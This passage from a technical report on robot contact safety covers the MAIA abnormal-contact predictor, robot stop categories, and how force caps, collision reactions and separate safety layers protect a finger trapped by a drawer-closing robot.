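Qiao and colleagues built MAIA, a system that tries to warn before contact goes wrong. It predicts the images and forces that the robot's planned actions would produce. Its dataset, CRIA, has 2,852 trajectories from 18 tasks, including inserting plugs, wiping, pressing switches, pulling a zip and opening a drawer. Of these trajectories, 1,817 contain at least one abnormal contact. For each task, the dataset includes normal and deliberately abnormal demonstrations recorded by people, and at least 50 runs by the VLA π0.5.

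Annotators marked every video frame as normal or abnormal based on the contact, not on whether the run succeeded. A run that jams, recovers and succeeds therefore still has frames marked abnormal. The drawer example would need labels of this kind.

MAIA learns in three stages:

1. **Normal contact.** A pretrained video model learns to predict images and forces for the next 50 steps, or 1.7 seconds. It receives recent images, recent force readings, the instruction and the planned actions. This stage uses only normal runs.
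2. **Abnormal contact.** A smaller network learns from normal and abnormal runs to turn those predictions into a probability that abnormal contact will occur within the 50 steps. MAIA raises an alarm above 0.5, so its threshold has no conformal guarantee.
3. **New tasks.** For each new task, the parts that handle force and abnormal contact train on ten more runs.

The table compares MAIA with SAFE and WCM, another predictive model. A sustained warning begins in the 50 steps before the abnormal contact and continues until the contact starts. The warning times are medians over the events that had such a warning.

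| Measure | MAIA | WCM | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, 13 seen tasks | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.724 |
| Balanced accuracy, 5 new tasks | 0.710 | 0.539 | 0.495 |
| Events with a sustained warning, seen tasks | 46% | 24% | 18% |
| Events with a sustained warning, new tasks | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| Warning time, seen tasks | 0.93 s | 0.59 s | 0.63 s |
| Warning time, new tasks | 0.84 s | 0.48 s | 0.74 s |

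MAIA's warning times correspond to 28 and 25 steps at 30 steps a second. That is enough for several policy decisions, but more than half of the abnormal contacts came without a sustained warning. The comparison on new tasks also gives MAIA an advantage, because it used ten extra runs per task while SAFE received no training on them. MAIA's balanced accuracy on new tasks was 0.615 without extra runs and 0.762 with 25 per task, nearly the level for seen tasks.

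Qiao and colleagues trained versions of MAIA without force data to measure how much that data helps. The table gives balanced accuracy. The last column covers the only drawer task, which was one of the five new tasks.

| MAIA's inputs | Seen tasks | New tasks | Pulling a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.689 | 0.665 | 0.624 |
| Images and planned actions | 0.665 | 0.648 | 0.637 |
| Images, planned actions and force | 0.765 | 0.710 | 0.631 |

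Adding force data improved the average on both sets of tasks. Adding planned actions without force data slightly reduced it, probably because the same planned movement can lead to normal or abnormal contact. In wiping, for example, the arm moves much the same way whether or not the cloth is touching the surface. Force data raised balanced accuracy on the seen wiping tasks from 0.604 to 0.743.

Force data made no difference on the drawer task. This is only one task with ten training runs, and its typical problems, such as a missed grip on the handle, may be visible on camera. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a force sensor improves every contact monitor.

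The predictions also helped the robot choose its actions. π0.5 proposed eight chunks, MAIA estimated the probability of abnormal contact for each, and the robot carried out the first 20 actions of the chunk with the lowest estimate. Over 540 trials with each method, task success rose from 52.6% to 61.5% without retraining π0.5. Wiping improved most, from 46.7% to 66.7%, while insertion stayed at 63.3% even though MAIA's detection was most accurate there. This is probably because choosing among eight chunks helps only if at least one is good, and all eight may miss the socket by the same small distance.

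The same problem arises with the drawer. If the policy proposes a push with probability 0.99, all eight independent proposals will be pushes 92% of the time (0.99⁸). Even if MAIA rated all eight as dangerous, the robot would still carry out one of them unless the developer had also given it the option to stop.

### Which monitors can detect the finger?

None of these monitors can detect a finger hidden from every camera until the drawer touches it, though they differ after that. A force sensor's readings stay normal until contact, so MAIA's warning of almost a second wouldn't apply.

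| Basis of the score | Example | Evidence of the finger after contact |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's inputs | FIPER's novelty score | only if the images or pose become unusual |
| Internal features | SAFE | only if the stall changes the features over time |
| Proposed actions | ActProbe | only if the stall changes the plan |
| Video of the run | Agia's video model | lack of progress, possibly many seconds later |
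| Force and body sensors | Grambow and colleagues' autoencoder | resistance, within a fraction of a second |
| Images, planned actions and force | MAIA | resistance, if the model has learned to use it |

Like the policy, the first three monitors can't sense contact directly, although a few steps of history can reveal that the drawer has stalled. The video model uses a longer history, but it relies on visible progress, which can be a weak signal. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) points out that inserting a connector may change the image little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe force and torque sensing as the main safety interface for many contact-rich tasks. A force sensor used for monitoring also needs its own check, in case it fails and outputs zeros.

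A late alarm does the most harm if the robot's commands accumulate, because the force on the finger then rises by about 150 newtons a second. A delay of 0.4 seconds, like the camera monitor's in the pouring test, would let the force rise by about 60 newtons. The monitor's 1.23-second delay with the box would let it rise by about 185 newtons, above the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand. These delays come from other tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the force.

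A force alarm can shorten the push that follows the first impact if the robot stops or backs off in response, but even an immediate alarm can't soften the impact itself.

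## Stopping the robot and capping its force

If a robot traps someone's finger and an alarm goes off, the robot still has to lower the force on the finger. The standard response, a stop, can leave the finger clamped. Permanent limits on speed and force often protect people better because they work even if no alarm goes off.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

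| Stop category | What happens to the power | What holds the arm afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine cuts power to the motors at once | Mechanical brakes, if it has them |
| 1 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop, then lose power | Mechanical brakes, if it has them |
| 2 | The motors bring the arm to a controlled stop and keep their power | The motors |

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button. A protective stop comes from a safety function, such as a force limit or a scanner that detects someone entering the robot's workspace. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it ends with the power off, while a protective stop can also be category 2. Someone whose finger is caught in a drawer may not be able to reach a button, so the robot needs a protective stop.

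### Why the stop can't depend on the policy

The robot most needs to stop when the policy is confidently wrong, so something other than the policy has to trigger the stop. Engineers rate safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes a safety controller that meets this level on Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot. Engineers can calculate such a rating because they know how often the controller's parts fail, which parts have backups and which faults the controller can detect in itself.

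Nobody can do the same calculation for a neural network with billions of weights, so its developer would have to rely on testing. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once per million hours, the developer would need about three million hours of operation without one. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours. Even if none had failed dangerously, that would only show a rate below about 46 per million hours.

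Vorndamme and colleagues write that safety standards do not yet allow machine learning to control a robot's collision reactions, because machine learning offers no safety guarantees. The safety function also needs its own sensors. If it shares a wrist sensor with the policy and that sensor fails by outputting zeros, the policy keeps pushing and the stop never triggers.

### How much force builds up before the arm stops

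In the drawer example, suppose each command adds to the previous target, so the push on a trapped finger grows by 150 newtons a second. The stop triggers at 10 newtons, a threshold Vorndamme and colleagues used on a Franka arm because it caused no false alarms in their tests. Suppose also that the push keeps growing for 100 milliseconds after the decision to stop.

The drawer's first blow to the finger, roughly 159 newtons in the earlier calculation, peaks after 22 milliseconds and ends after about 44. A check that runs 1,000 times a second detects this blow almost immediately, but one that runs 15 times a second can miss it because its readings are 67 milliseconds apart. If it does, it detects the contact only when the push that follows reaches 10 newtons. The table gives the longest delay in each case.

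| Step | 15 updates a second | 1,000 updates a second |
|---|---|---|
| Force passes 10 N | 67 ms | 1 ms |
| Next reading detects it | 67 ms | 1 ms |
| Software decides to stop | 67 ms | 1 ms |
| Push stops growing | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 300 ms | 103 ms |
| Push on the finger by then | 45 N | 15 N |

The first impact is the same in both columns. With the faster check, the push that follows stays well below 42 newtons, the force at which the drawer's thin edge would reach the lower of the two pressure limits for a finger. With the slower check, the push exceeds that force. Checking even more often would hardly help, because braking already takes up almost all of the 103 milliseconds.

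If the robot relied on the policy to stop, the delay would be much longer. With half-second action chunks and 100 milliseconds to compute the next one, the total delay could reach 0.77 seconds, and the robot could push with 115 newtons of force. This assumes the policy detects the problem at the first opportunity, which a policy without force data may not do.

### When a stop keeps the finger clamped

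How much a stop helps the finger depends on what the arm maintains after stopping. Suppose the push has reached 45 newtons, so the virtual spring is stretched by 4.5 centimetres. The finger's stiffness is 75,000 N/m, as in the earlier impact calculation.

| What the stop does | Force left on the finger |
|---|---|
| Keeps the last commanded target | 45 N |
| Locks the brakes | 45 N, falling slowly as the flesh gives way |
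| Moves the target to the arm's measured position | 0.6 N |

Moving the target removes the stretch from the spring, and the finger can then push the soft arm back by a fraction of a millimetre. A stiff position controller would release less of the force. Locked brakes release almost none of it, so cutting the power can be one of the worst choices for a trapped finger, even though it sounds like the safest.

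Vorndamme and colleagues write that stopping is the only collision reaction in current standards. It was adopted because it prevents a robot from crushing someone by continuing to push. They count a body part as clamped if the robot holds it against something for more than half a second, so a robot that stops in time can still become a clamping hazard if nobody frees the person.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If the robot's gripper needs power to hold on, a category 0 stop makes it drop its load, and an arm without brakes sags onto whatever is below it. A robot that balances on two legs may fall over. If a 1.7-metre robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second.

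### Going limp or backing away

Vorndamme and colleagues compared ten ways a robot can react to a collision. Most use an estimate of the outside force, which the robot calculates from its joint torques. The table describes the main types.

| Reaction | What the arm does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the position where it detected the contact | Clamping |
| Go limp | Supports only its own weight, so that a person can push it away | Drifting into something or tipping its load |
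| Yield actively | Moves in the direction of the outside force, faster if the force is larger | Moving too fast |
| Retreat | Moves several centimetres in the direction of the outside force | Hitting someone behind it |
| Go limp but stay level | Lets a person push the gripper away but not tilt it | Drifting into something |

In one test, the arm moved at 0.228 metres a second into an artificial hand that imitates the springiness of a real one. In another, the arm hit a bar above it while the artificial hand lay underneath, so retreating could cause a second collision. Active yielding made the arm move much too fast, sometimes beyond its own limits. One type of retreat made the arm strike the artificial hand, though with less force than the limit. Stopping and going limp did best overall, but stopping still risked clamping. Vorndamme and colleagues chose some of the pass marks from experience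 because the injury data they needed don't exist.

In the same study, a version of going limp that makes the arm feel lighter tilted the load by more than the 10 degrees allowed. Keeping the gripper level while letting the arm move held the tilt within that limit, which would matter for a robot carrying hot coffee.

Going limp frees the trapped finger only if the person can push the drawer back. On a cheap arm with stiff gears, a child might not be able to. A retreat requires no strength from the person, and it also opens the drawer if the gripper is holding the handle. But a retreat depends on a good estimate of the force's direction. Suppose the finger pushes back with 10 newtons and the estimate has a sideways error of 7.5 newtons, the typical error of Chen and colleagues' uncorrected observer. The arm would retreat 37 degrees off course. Over the 9 centimetres used in one of the tests,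 it would move more than 5 centimetres sideways, perhaps into the person.

The robot also needs a safe way to resume. In the system described by Vorndamme and colleagues, the robot waits for a signal, returns to the point of the collision and continues the task. The signal can be a touch, a command or the end of a waiting period. A waiting period would be a poor choice for the drawer, because the finger might still be there.

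### Robots that can fall over

Digit's emergency stop is category 1. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop gently without falling. The robot therefore keeps moving for a moment after someone presses the button, and its safety during that time depends on its balance software.

Agility's newest model, Digit 5, which the company presented on 15 September 2026, tries to avoid contact altogether. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It can also stand still or move out of the way. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A robot that is already sitting has less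 far to fall and may be able to lose power without toppling.

Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, and Agility built this one to work without them. Claims Journal cautions that legged robots are still less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled robots. Its report gives no detection distance or reaction time, so the video is weak evidence of how well the system works.

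Detecting nearby people could prevent the drawer accident without a force sensor, if the sensors have a wider view than the policy's cameras and detect the person whose finger is behind the drawer front. Detection can't protect someone the robot is dressing or feeding, because a robot that sits down whenever a person is close can't do those jobs.

ISO is still preparing an international standard for balancing robots. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year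 timeline, which would mean publication around mid-2028.

ISO 25785-1 will cover only workplaces closed to the public, and only the robot itself. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots. ISO was also preparing to replace ISO 13482:2014, for service robots in homes and other settings. The replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval phase by June 2026.

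China has moved faster. Its first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people and joint controllers that update at least 1,000 times a second. Even at that speed, a rigid 60-kilogram robot that walks into someone's chest hits with about 390 newtons by the earlier impact formula, above the 280-newton limit for a brief impact there. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry is also consulting on plans for mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December 2026.

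### Force caps that don't need an alarm

A controller can limit the force on the finger without detecting the finger. The table shows three ways to do this in the drawer example, where the arm's stiffness is normally 1,000 N/m.

| Limit | Effect on the finger | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the target within 2 cm of the arm | The push can't exceed 20 N | The arm can't close a drawer that needs more than 20 N |
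| Lower the stiffness to 200 N/m | The push grows by 30 N a second, not 150 | The arm lags 15 mm behind its target, not 3 mm, against 3 N of friction |
| Slow the last 3 cm from 0.15 to 0.04 m/s | The first blow is about 42 N, not 159 N | Each closing takes about half a second longer |

The first limit is the clipping that Luo and colleagues used. It is also the simplest example of a safety filter, a program that changes the policy's command as little as possible to keep it within a limit:

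minimise |x_commanded − x_policy|, subject to k × |x_commanded − x_actual| ≤ F_max

Here x_policy is the target the policy outputs and F_max is the highest force allowed. If the target is within the limit, the filter leaves it unchanged; otherwise, it moves the target to the nearest permitted point. Even if the policy is completely wrong about the finger, the push won't exceed 20 newtons as long as the stiffness value is correct. Since an arm's stiffness can vary with its posture, a developer should set the limit for the stiffest posture.

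The speed limit is necessary because the filter doesn't stop the moving mass of the arm and drawer. Together, the first and third limits would give an initial impact of roughly 42 newtons, then a push of at most 20. The robot would need to know where the drawer closes in order to slow down in time, but it wouldn't need a force sensor.

A cap on energy limits force less directly. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes energy tanks, in which software tracks how much energy the controller may still add to a movement. Closing a sticky drawer with 12 newtons over 30 centimetres takes 3.6 joules. If the energy used to stretch the virtual spring counts against the budget, the same 3.6 joules would allow a push of √(2 × 1,000 × 3.6), or 85 newtons, against a finger. An energy budget large enough for the job can therefore allow far more force than the job needs. The survey recommends combining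 energy limits with explicit limits on force, including how fast it rises and how long it lasts.

### A model that adjusts the stiffness

A fixed stiffness suits some tasks better than others. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CompliantVLA-adaptor*, let a vision-language model choose it. About once a second, the model (GPT-4o mini, for example) receives camera images, the instruction and the measured force. It judges whether the arm is moving freely, approaching something, in contact or withdrawing, and then sets a stiffness for each direction. A controller that runs 1,000 times a second adjusts the result:

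K_final = K_model × α, with α between 0.2 and 1

When the measured force exceeds a safe threshold, α falls and the arm becomes softer. The VLA still chooses the movements, about three times a second, and needs no retraining. The fast controller doesn't wait for the language model, so a slow answer delays only setting the basic stiffness.

The team tested the adaptor with three VLAs (π0, RDT-1B and OpenVLA-OFT) on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg and opening and closing drawers. A trial counted as a failure if the force exceeded 30 newtons three times in a row. Under this rule, the adaptor raised average success from 9.86% to 17.29% and improved results on seven of the eight tasks. The best result on any single task rose from 54% to 76%.

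Zhang and colleagues report that excessive force ended many of the original policies' trials, especially with plugs and drawers, and that the adaptor made this much less common. They don't give a separate count of force violations, so the success rates are the only overall measure. They replaced the original controller with a softer one at the same time as they added the language model. They didn't test a soft controller at a fixed stiffness, so it isn't clear how much the language model contributed.

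In the drawer example, softening the arm only delays the danger. The lowest α reduces the stiffness from 1,000 N/m to 200 N/m. If the policy keeps adding to its previous target, the push still grows by 30 newtons a second and reaches the 140-newton limit for a trapped hand after 4.7 seconds instead of 0.93. The developer would still need to limit the distance between the target and the arm.

### Failed tasks and false stops

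Force limits can make a robot much less useful. In the simulations with a force limit, fewer than one in five trials succeeded, even with the adaptor. Policies tested on similar simulated tasks without a limit have succeeded about 94% of the time. This comparison is rough, because the policies and tasks differ and simulated contact forces can be unrealistic, but it suggests that many successful runs involve forces that nobody measured.

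Some jobs need more force than a cap that protects fingers would allow. A robot that lifts a patient must exert hundreds of newtons, so its developer has to spread the force over a large area and control where the robot touches the person.

Alarms can also stop the robot when nothing is wrong. Closing an ordinary drawer produces a bump when the gripper touches the front and another when the drawer reaches the cabinet. A 10-newton threshold checked 1,000 times a second could stop the robot at both. The software could ignore the second bump if the drawer is within a few millimetres of closed, since a trapped finger would hold it further open. Vorndamme and colleagues explain that telling a collision from the normal forces of a task generally requires either a very accurate model of those forces or a large difference in size between the two. Neither may be available when a robot pushes a sticky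 drawer.

Trapped fingers are also rare, so most alarms would be false even with a good monitor. If one closing in 10,000 traps a finger and the monitor raises a false alarm in 5% of the others, it stops the robot unnecessarily about 500 times for every finger it could save. An owner who has to restart the robot each time may well turn the monitor off. People are more likely to accept the caps in the table above, which add half a second to each closing and occasionally leave a drawer open.

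### Separate safety layers or more data?

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue against relying on good training data alone to make a policy safe, which some developers hope to do. They accept that safety training improves a model's typical behaviour, but say that nothing inside the model can keep its output from reaching the motors when the model is wrong. They add that real-world datasets rarely contain catastrophic failures, so a policy gets the least training on the situations where mistakes matter most.

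The drawer example supports this argument. If a finger is trapped in one of every 10,000 closings, even a million recorded closings would contain only about 100 trapped fingers. Without force readings, those 100 cases would do little to make the policy less confident in pushing.

Kim and colleagues propose a safety layer that is separate from the policy and can't be bypassed by it. One part monitors the robot's perception, plans and movements for signs of risk. Another can reject a plan before the robot starts, or change a motor command just before it takes effect. In the drawer example, this part might reject a plan to close the drawer while a child is standing beside it, and the 20-newton filter could change the motor commands. Developers can test and update both parts without retraining the policy.

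A simple safety layer also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot handing someone a knife. A filter that checks only physical limits can't detect the danger, and a language model might detect it but is too slow to prevent a collision. Filters also rely on models of the robot and its surroundings, which can be wrong in an unfamiliar kitchen. Nor does a force cap choose the robot's next action. If the policy keeps pushing, the cap just holds the push at 20 newtons, whereas a policy trained on force data could learn to open the drawer again.

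So better data and separate safety layers do different jobs. The position paper by Kim and colleagues doesn't measure how many injuries such layers would prevent. Its case for an outside limit is still strong wherever a developer can state the limit in newtons or metres per second, but it is weaker for dangers that depend on context, where the outside layer may need its own learned model.

Vorndamme and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. Engineers would first test each collision reaction in each type of contact and approve the ones that stay within the limits. A learned system could then choose among the approved reactions, so a bad choice might spoil the task but shouldn't hurt anyone. This works only if the robot identifies the type of contact correctly. If it mistakes a finger for a sticky rail, it may choose a reaction that engineers approved only for rails.
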